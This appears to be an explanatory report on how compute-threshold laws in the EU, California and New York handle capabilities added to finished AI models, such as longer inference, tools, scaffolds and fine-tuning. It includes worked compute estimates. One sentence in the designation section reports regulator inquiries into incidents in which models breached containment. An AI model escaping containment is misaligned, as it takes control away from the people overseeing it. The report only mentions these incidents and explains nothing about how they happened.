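# Governing AI capabilities that are assembled when a model is run

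## Training, inference and what can be added to a finished model

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a very large set of numbers. A developer sets those numbers by training the model, which is expensive, and anyone with access can then run it as often as they like. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tied developers' duties to the amount of computation used in training, which made sense while training determined most of what a model could do. But people also improve finished models. They let a model work longer on a problem, connect it to a search engine or a company's files, wrap it in software that operates a computer, or load a few extra numbers that adapt it to one task. These additions usually cost far less than the original training, and many are made after the point where the rules apply. The main questions in governing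 capabilities assembled when a model is run are how much these additions contribute and who should be responsible for them.

### Weights, training and inference

The numbers that make up a model are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes them as the strengths of connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm compares it with the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A language model first practises predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the shorter rounds of post-training that follow, developers show the model good answers, or reward it for outputs that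 people prefer or that a program can check. The trained model, before anything is added for use, is called the base model, though some writers use that name only for the product of pre-training.

Inference is running the finished model. Someone types a question, the computer passes it through the weights, and the model produces an answer one token at a time. Inference normally doesn't change the weights, so a document a user supplies today has no effect tomorrow unless somebody supplies it again.

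All this work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model's weights. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce xAI's model Grok 4. One A100 running at full speed would take about 2.6 million weeks to perform that many operations.

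People almost always use an AI model as part of a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. The boundary between model and system is less settled than this example suggests. Heim and Koessler found no common distinction. They counted weights and source code as part of the model and everything else as part of the system.

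### Why the rules attach to the trained model

Frontier training is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train, though these figures are quite uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year. Few organisations can match this growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers it covers each had computing capacity at the end of 2025 equivalent to between about 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips (SpaceXAI) and about 1.7 million (OpenAI). Five cloud and internet companies own around 71% of the world's AI compute. A regulator who wants to know about the most capable models therefore has only a few firms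 to contact.

Compute can also be counted. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it before release, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Outsiders can approximate it with a rule of thumb, multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, apply this rule to a model with 13 billion weights and a trillion training tokens and get about 8 × 10²² FLOP. Frontier laboratories have since stopped reporting how many weights their models have, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that independent estimates of training compute remain possible.

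*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds two physical advantages. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and a government can keep chips from a buyer more easily than it can keep ideas from one. The paper acknowledges that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are on it, and that learning this would require the owner to monitor its customers and report on them.

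Training compute was attractive as a proxy for risk because of scaling laws, the regularity that more training compute brings predictably better performance within a family of models. When the European Union's AI Act was being drafted, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and served as a reasonable stand-in for capability. Heim and Koessler recommend a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and warn against using it alone to decide what a developer must do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "model-level governance" for the wider practice of basing safety measures on what a particular model can do. Most of this governance so far takes place before release.

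The concentration is less secure than the price of a training run suggests. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at around $5 billion, of which only about a tenth paid for the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. A competitor that learns from the leader which ideas work might skip much of that spending, although Denain and Wu found mixed evidence of this at the two Chinese companies they also examined. The number of models above any fixed compute threshold also grows over time. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP appeared in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

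### What an addition changes

The simplest thing to add to a finished model is computation. Each token takes some to generate, so a model uses more when it writes out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought). A user can also run the model many times and choose among the results by majority vote or with a verifier, a second model that rates each attempt. These methods leave the weights unchanged but make each answer more expensive. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, in the work they reviewed, chain of thought multiplied the computation per answer by about ten, and generating and rating 100 candidate solutions multiplied it by about 200. In 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to inference.

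Other additions change the input. A user can write fuller instructions or include a few solved examples. In retrieval, a program searches a store of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the input. The model can then use facts that were not in its training data.

A language model by itself produces only text, but tools let it take other actions. Software around the model, called a scaffold, scans the text for requests in an agreed format, such as to open a web page or run code. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the process. A model that pursues a goal over many steps in such a loop is called an agent. Scaffolds can also store notes between steps or divide a job among several copies of the model.

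The last group of additions alters the weights in effect but leaves the original file unchanged. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user loads onto the base model, and the two compute the answer together. A conditioning module feeds the unchanged model an extra signal, such as a learned prefix (numbers that sit in front of the input as if they were words) or, for an image generator, a reference picture. Both change the output that the base model would have produced for the same request.

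These methods work in different ways, but a single product may use all of them. A coding agent, for example, reads retrieved files, runs tests with its tools and tries several repairs before choosing one.

### Who does the training, and when

Whether an addition needs training is a separate matter, and one on which people often talk past each other.

Some additions, including worked examples in the prompt, majority voting and many scaffolds, need no further training because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Davidson and colleagues list the one-time training compute for these methods as zero, so a total of training compute will not reflect any improvement they produce.

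Other additions need a little training, which someone other than the model's developer can do. Schick and colleagues made Toolformer, an early tool-using model, from GPT-J, which another team had trained with 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Teaching it to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools took about 10¹⁹ FLOP more, or roughly 0.1% of the original amount. Across the additions that Davidson and colleagues review, including Toolformer, fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised body of data) usually took less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. Adapters also belong in this group, because someone has to train them before they can be loaded.

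Some additions to a finished model would achieve much less without training that the developer did earlier. Reasoning models are the important example. They give better answers by writing a long chain of thought, which takes extra computation at inference. Goemans and colleagues point out that giving earlier models more computation was not very effective, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, made models able to benefit from it. The developer does this training before release, so a user sees only the extra computation at inference. The training can take little compute relative to the improvement it makes possible. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, took less than 10% of the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, its probable base; for DeepSeek's R1-Zero the share was about a fifth. Tool use is also coming to depend on earlier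 training. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate practice environments for post-training, including tool specifications, so a customer who connects Kimi K2 to a new tool benefits from practice that took place before release.

The difference matters for regulation because the computation is counted in different places. A developer's reasoning training counts toward the developer's total if the rule includes post-training, but it adds only a few per cent, which may understate its importance. An adapter trained by someone else counts toward that person's total, if anyone keeps one. A longer run on an existing reasoning model adds nothing to any total of training compute, even though the resulting capability did require training.

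### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a mathematics test and ten more on a test of general knowledge are not the same improvement, which makes additions hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit. Let P(C) be the performance of a base model trained with compute C, and suppose that an addition lifts it to P′. Find the amount of training compute, C′, at which a model of the same family would perform that well without the addition. Then

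compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C, where P(C′) = P′.

The definition assumes that each model uses its training compute optimally, so C and C′ are the minimum amounts needed.

In an invented example, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a test of factual questions without a search engine and 52% with one. For models in this family, each doubling of training compute adds four percentage points. A model without search would therefore need three doublings to reach 52%, which is 2³ = 8 times the compute, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The search engine's compute-equivalent gain is 8.

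Suppose instead that each doubling had added only one point. The search engine still raises the score from 40% to 52%, but matching it now takes 12 doublings, so the gain is 4,096. A very large gain may mean that the addition is powerful, or only that extra training does little for the task. Davidson and colleagues got a gain of 1.2 million when they fitted such a line to published results on one mathematics benchmark, and they judged some of their estimates of this kind implausibly high. The ratio has no meaning for tasks that no bare model can do at all, such as running a chemistry experiment with laboratory equipment.

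The estimated gains have other limits. The gain can change with the size of the model, so a figure from a small model may not apply to a large one. Each figure also applies only to a particular test, because a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with nearly everything. Multiplying the gains of two additions may overstate their combined gain, since Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns, though they lacked the data to check. They ran no experiments of their own and often had only a lower bound, from cases where a small model with an addition beat a larger one without it. Most of the additions they could measure had gains above 5, which gives a rough sense of scale, but they trust the overall pattern more than any single estimate.

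### Non-model gains

Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training. They divide these gains into three kinds. Inference gain comes from more computation when the model is run. Systems gain comes from bespoke work on top of the model, including scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developers and testers could not access, such as classified data, specialised hardware or expertise that only a government holds.

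Asset gain is the only gain defined by who holds the material rather than by how the material works. A classified report reaches the model by the same route as a public one, but a developer can test a model with public documents before releasing it, while the effect of secret documents is very hard to estimate. The paper also lists gains that may grow in future, which come from putting models into robots, from models whose weights keep changing during use, and from the combined effects of many AI systems interacting.

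The boundaries between these categories are blurry, so the scheme is more useful for identifying where an improvement enters than for dividing credit for it. Goemans and colleagues describe non-model gains as independent of advances in the base model, but they also say that inference gain took off only once developers had trained models to reason. What counts as systems gain also depends on where "standard" post-training ends, and they acknowledge that many tools and prompting methods once counted as enhancements are now ubiquitous.

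Goemans and colleagues also address a more basic objection, that the base model still limits what any scaffold or longer run can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, Google DeepMind's system for finding software flaws, did use models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this, and they agree that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance the frontier. But they argue that as cheap additions improve what ordinary models can do, more actors become able to produce dangerous results, even if whoever has the best model still gets the best performance. They therefore want to supplement model-level governance rather than replace it.

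## What training-compute thresholds count

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, or the law presumes that they do. The European Union, California and New York each have one. The thresholds differ in size and in some of what developers must count, but all of them cover the compute used to produce the model's weights and exclude the compute used to run the finished model.

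### The European thresholds

The EU's AI Act puts duties on "providers", the companies or other bodies that develop a model and place it on the market under their own name. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, pass information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough for this stricter class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

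The Act gives no FLOP figure for when a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the figure at more than 10²³ FLOP, for a model that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. The figure is only a guide. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a model below the threshold can still count if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. The number of weights would be a poor substitute for training compute, as two examples in the annex to the guidelines show. A model with 3.8 billion weights took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while one with only 600 million took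 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. So far the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office expects to use its formal powers when such discussions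 fail.

The threshold of 10²⁵ dates from the 2023 negotiations, and the Commission can change it without reopening the Act. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and national governments had urged an update, and that observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, and it has not announced one since. The EU did amend the Act in 2026, but the changes described in the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025) mainly concern the dates for other parts of the law, especially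 the rules for high-risk systems.

### The American thresholds

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first American threshold. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and cloud providers were to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

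California adopted the same figure in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (roughly, what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its developer must publish a report on the model before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, the developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

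SB 53's total explicitly includes the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A company therefore can't stay below 10²⁶ operations by splitting its training into a base run and a series of updates. The wording is less clear about whether a firm that fine-tunes a model another firm trained with 10²⁶ operations must count the whole original run or only its own small addition. Everything on SB 53's list is a kind of training or a change to the model, so adding a search tool or running the same weights for longer doesn't increase the total.

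New York's RAISE Act has moved towards California's approach. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training compute costs. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amendments kept the 10²⁶ figure but replaced the cost condition with California's test of $500 million in company revenue. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

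A federal law could override both statutes. In 2025 Congress twice declined to attach a ban on state AI regulation to a larger bill, the first time by a Senate vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and requested a legislative proposal to override them. The order did not itself invalidate any state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

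### Which operations go into the total

The Commission uses two definitions of "training compute", both set out in an annex. For an ordinary general-purpose model, a provider counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. To find out whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must use a broader, cumulative total that also includes compute used to prepare for those updates.

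The broader total rests on recital 111 of the Act, an explanatory passage that covers activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission derives from this a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Pre-training compute counts, and so does the compute used to generate synthetic data (text that another model writes for use in training), unless those data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. A developer that merges the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, must also count the compute that went into those weights.

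The Commission also lists work that a provider may leave out:

- tests and red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour), since these diagnose the model without improving it;
- experiments that taught the researchers something but whose results they discarded;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

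Distillation is the exception that could let the most capability escape the thresholds. A small model can learn much from a model that took a lot of compute to train, but that compute isn't counted in the small model's total.

The annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but the general rule covers most of it. Compute used to adjust the weights in favour of successful attempts counts because it updates the weights directly. Compute used to generate those attempts should count too, because it contributes to the model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, likewise concludes that when a developer builds chain of thought or repeated sampling into training, the added compute belongs in the total.

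Neither of the Commission's lists includes inference for users. The recital refers to compute used for training and to activities before deployment, and answering a customer is neither, although the general rule, read alone, might seem to include it because a model that uses more compute on a question is often more capable. Erben and colleagues explicitly regard inference-time techniques as outside a threshold aimed at developers, because people apply them downstream, but they say a combined measure of training and inference compute might be useful in some settings.

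The same computation can therefore count toward a training-compute threshold or not, depending on its purpose. If a developer has a model write a thousand attempts at a proof and trains on the successful ones, the compute counts toward the total, but if a customer has the same model write a thousand attempts and keeps the best, it does not. This is a reasonable way to define training, and it is a problem only if the total is meant to indicate what a person can do with the model.

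A provider that keeps training a model after release can cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold months later, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle. The Commission expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout. A separate test applies when another company modifies the model. In most cases, that company becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

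### A model just below the threshold

Take a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. For a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, the Commission accepts the rule of thumb

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are, for this purpose, the weights. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about four more. For this model,

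6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is 63 times the 10²³ guide, so the model is almost certainly a general-purpose model and its provider has the basic duties. It is also 37% below 10²⁵, so the presumption of systemic risk does not apply. The American threshold is about sixteen times the model's training compute.

The provider could check the figure against its hardware using the Commission's other method, which multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission's example assumes that it achieves half of this. At that rate, 5,000 H100s would need about 30 days to train the model.

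Now suppose the provider improves the model before release. It has a copy of the model write a trillion tokens of synthetic text, which takes only two operations per weight per token, and trains the model on the best tenth. It then adds reasoning training that uses a fifth as much compute as pre-training, about the share that Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. After release, users generate 45 trillion tokens with the model.

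| Work | Compute (FLOP) | In the EU total? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing 1 trillion tokens of private synthetic text | 1.4 × 10²³ | Yes, including discarded text |
| Training on the best 100 billion of them | 4.2 × 10²² | Yes |
| Reasoning training | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating 45 trillion tokens for users | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

The counted work comes to about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold of 10²⁵. Reasoning training may have changed what the model can do more than any other step after pre-training, but it added only 13% of the threshold to the total. The synthetic text added very little. Serving users took as much compute as pre-training, but none of it counts toward the total.

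The boundary is also imprecise, because the guidelines let providers use any method of estimation they believe is accurate to within 30%. A true figure 30% above 7.7 × 10²⁴ would be almost exactly 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues note that estimates based on hardware and estimates based on the number of weights can differ by as much as a factor of two, and recommend that providers report both. A developer planning a model of this size has a reason to choose the method that gives the lower estimate.

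### Designation below the threshold

Under Article 51, the European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this power exists for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold.

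Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for the Commission to consider. Training compute is one, along with the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Others are the model's results on capability tests, its ability to learn new tasks, its degree of autonomy, the tools it can access, and its numbers of business customers and end users. The guidelines also cover more than compute when a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced despite exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP. They strongly advise the provider to describe, among other things, the expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can take in at once).

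So the Commission could probably designate the 70-billion-weight model if the model matched the most advanced ones once it had tools. The Commission would have good grounds if the provider supplied those tools, or if tests showed that almost any competent user could add them. A private scaffold that one customer built would be a harder case, because the Commission designates models, and results achieved with expensive outside software may depend more on the customer's skill than on the model. The Court of Justice has final authority over how broadly the Act can be interpreted.

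Designation is also hard to use against dangerous additions because the law compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, which the Commission says is a moving standard. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model, with a good scaffold, could do this year what only the leading models could do two years ago. If that was dangerous then, it may well be dangerous now, and more people can afford it. But the model would not match today's most advanced models, so its capabilities alone might not justify designation. Its impact still could, for instance if it had a very large number of users. An obscure model used by a few capable attackers would not qualify on either ground.

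The designation process is also slow. A provider whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and often knows before training begins that it will cross. Its stricter duties start when the model meets the threshold and continue while the Commission considers any objection. A provider below the threshold acquires those duties only when the Commission informs it of a designation, which requires somebody to have noticed the model and gathered evidence about it. The Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026. By November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. Finding a modest model that somebody has turned into a dangerous system is a different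 task from questioning two of the world's best-known developers. LexisNexis reported that the criteria for systemic risk were among the items the Commission could set aside, according to the same internal note that listed the review of the compute threshold as a priority.

### Hooker's criticism and the case for a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. She saw no clear scientific justification for either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and argued that a fixed number would soon be out of date. She also objected that the policies did not explain how to count operations in newer kinds of models, and that training compute does not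 reflect much of what makes a model good, including data quality and better optimisation methods.

Heim and Koessler make a more modest case for using thresholds as a first filter. A crude filter can still be useful, because a developer's obligations depend on the closer review that follows. Training compute is also harder to manipulate than the result of a capability test, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a benchmark but can't easily reduce training compute without making the model worse.

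Erben and colleagues, including Heim, answered Hooker point by point. They have a good reply on how to count compute, and the Commission has since settled several of the questions she raised in its annex, for example by telling providers to count every operation equally whatever its numerical precision. They largely concede her point about the choice of number. They would adjust the threshold as the frontier moves so that it always covers the ten to twenty most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU figure to 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ already catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They answer the objection that small models can be highly capable by saying that the Commission can designate those models individually.

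This defence works better for a filter's false alarms than for its misses. A developer whose harmless model is caught has to do some testing and paperwork, and in Europe can contest the result. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody then examines it more closely. Additions to finished models make such misses more likely. Most of the additions that Davidson and colleagues could measure had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5. With a gain of 5, the 70-billion-weight model performs on the task in question like one trained with about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times the EU threshold. It would take a gain of 16 to pass the American threshold, or the EU's if the Commission adopted the proposed increase. These figures hold only for particular tasks, and a model that is much better at one task need not be dangerous, but a regulator concerned with one kind of harm, such as cyberattacks,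 has to consider the particular tasks involved.

Much of the disagreement is about what a threshold is for, a question that Erben and colleagues put to regulators. One possible purpose is to give governments early notice of what the newest models can do. A threshold for this purpose should rise as the frontier moves, and additions matter less, because the leading developers use them too and their systems will usually show a new ability first. Another is to cover every model that reaches a certain level of capability. That threshold should fall over time as training becomes more efficient, and additions are a reason to lower it further. No single number can serve both purposes, and the proposal to raise the EU threshold makes sense only for the first.

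The reply to Hooker also relies heavily on the European Commission's power to designate models, which has no equivalent in California's SB 53. A model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is not a frontier model under SB 53, however well it performs after someone adds to it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether the definition needs updating, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

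## Spending more computation on each answer

Training-compute thresholds don't count inference, so a user can give a finished model ten or ten thousand times more computation per answer without changing its legal status. How much this matters depends on how much the extra computation improves the answers. If ten times more inference helped as much as ten times more training, a model well below a threshold could match one well above it. Researchers have estimated how much inference can substitute for training several times since 2023, and tests on hacking tasks in 2026 showed that current models keep improving when given far more computation than usual.

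### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and search

A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, roughly two operations per weight, however hard the question is. A problem with twenty steps may need more computation than one token allows. When the model writes the steps out, each result becomes part of the input for the next token, so the model can build on it. Longer reasoning also gives the model room to detect a mistake and start again. But an early error stays in the text and can make later steps wrong.

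Repeated sampling runs many attempts side by side. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. If each one independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 100 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 87%. The same amount of computation raises that chance to only 1% if the model solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts.

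When a model makes many attempts at a problem, the user still has to pick out a successful one. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this automatically and get nearly all the benefit of the extra attempts. Majority voting needs no tests, but it fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, adding more attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

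The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much a reliable check on answers helps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models answer the same question repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, this raised the share solved by 25 percentage points when the software indicated whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not. Even the lower figure overstates the benefit to a user who cannot recognise the right answer, because the researchers credited a run if any of its answers was correct.

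Search combines the two approaches. The model proposes several next steps, a scoring method rates the partial solutions, and the software uses more computation on the promising ones. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows how much search can improve performance. Its neural network suggested likely moves and estimated who would win, and a search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the program's estimated rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without; the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. By the usual formula for such ratings, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it. Go is unusually well suited to search because the rules define every legal move and each game ends with a winner. Mathematics and programming are closer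 to Go in this respect than most chatbot requests are.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Early language models made poor use of extra time because pre-training had trained them to imitate text, and most published text presents a finished argument without the false starts. A model told to think for longer would often continue with a wrong approach or repeat itself.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improved chain-of-thought reasoning. The developer has the model write many chains of thought for the same problem, checks the final answers, and adjusts the weights to make the kinds of reasoning that reached correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write examples of good reasoning by hand. Over many problems, the model learns to split a question into parts, test results and abandon approaches that aren't working, because these habits lead to correct answers more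 often. They also take more text, so the model learns to write at greater length.

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition. Accuracy rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the computation spent on each question. Both charts had logarithmic scales, so each further improvement required multiplying the compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on three science and mathematics benchmarks. That figure combines the effects of the new training and the longer answers.

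Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute. xAI reportedly used about as much on it for Grok 4 as on pre-training, according to Ord, who doubts that it improved the model much.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, writing for Epoch AI, compared several techniques for trading off training compute against inference compute. They thought the rate of exchange varied too much between techniques and subjects for a precise general figure. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique could save around one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference. Saving that much in training requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

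Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew on this work and on a 2021 paper by Andy Jones about the board game Hex. The original version of his report, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), contains a formula for estimating what a model can do with extra inference:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

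The last term counts only the increase over normal use. Using ten times the inference compute therefore has about the same effect as using five times the pre-training compute, because 10⁰·⁷ ≈ 5. The exponent of 0.7 lies within a range of 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent increase in pre-training compute is between three and ten times.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, write that for most tasks, two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance usually levels off. The tradeoff extends further in mathematics and coding, where five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute saves three to four orders of magnitude of training compute.

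| Estimate | Increase in inference | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Ord's formula | 10 times | about 5 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The model with 70 billion weights was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the formula, doubling its inference per answer would be enough to make it perform like a model at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To perform like one at the American threshold of 10²⁶, it would need about 52 times the normal inference, which somebody with one hard problem could easily afford. The multiple would be 16 to 250 if the true coefficient is between 1 and 0.5.

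The estimates agree partly because they share a source. Pistillo and Villalobos take their rates from the 2023 work, which Villalobos co-wrote, and Ord relies on it too. That work came out before the first reasoning models. The exchange also has limits in both directions. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that the useful range is often a few orders of magnitude, beyond which extra compute of one kind does little to replace the other. The 0.7 slope applies only within that range.

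Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators convert inference compute above a normal level into equivalent training compute, add it to the model's actual training compute, and treat a threshold as crossed if the total exceeds it. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10¹⁵ FLOP for inference, where 10¹¹ would be normal. They describe this as an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and treat it as equivalent to increasing training compute by two orders of magnitude. This brings the model's total to 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold.

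They have two doubts about the idea. Developers may have little reason to rely on heavy inference, since it makes every request more expensive. And because extra inference can replace so much training compute in mathematics and coding, regulators would have to watch hundreds of models trained with 10²³ FLOP or more, and many smaller ones. Defining "normal" is also a problem. For a model of that size, generating one token takes roughly 10¹¹ FLOP, so an ordinary answer of a thousand tokens would use a thousand times the baseline. A law would have to define a standard answer and also decide whose use counts, since the developer of an open-weight model cannot know how long other people run it.

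### Token budgets and training compute

Ruiloba Portilla tested the exchange rate on newer models during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the data came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models on standard tests and publishes the results. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by tokens used and estimated training compute, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

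Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off, and returns diminished for models from every half-year period. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the tests they could also use more tokens before the gains stopped. At any number of tokens, models trained with more compute scored higher.

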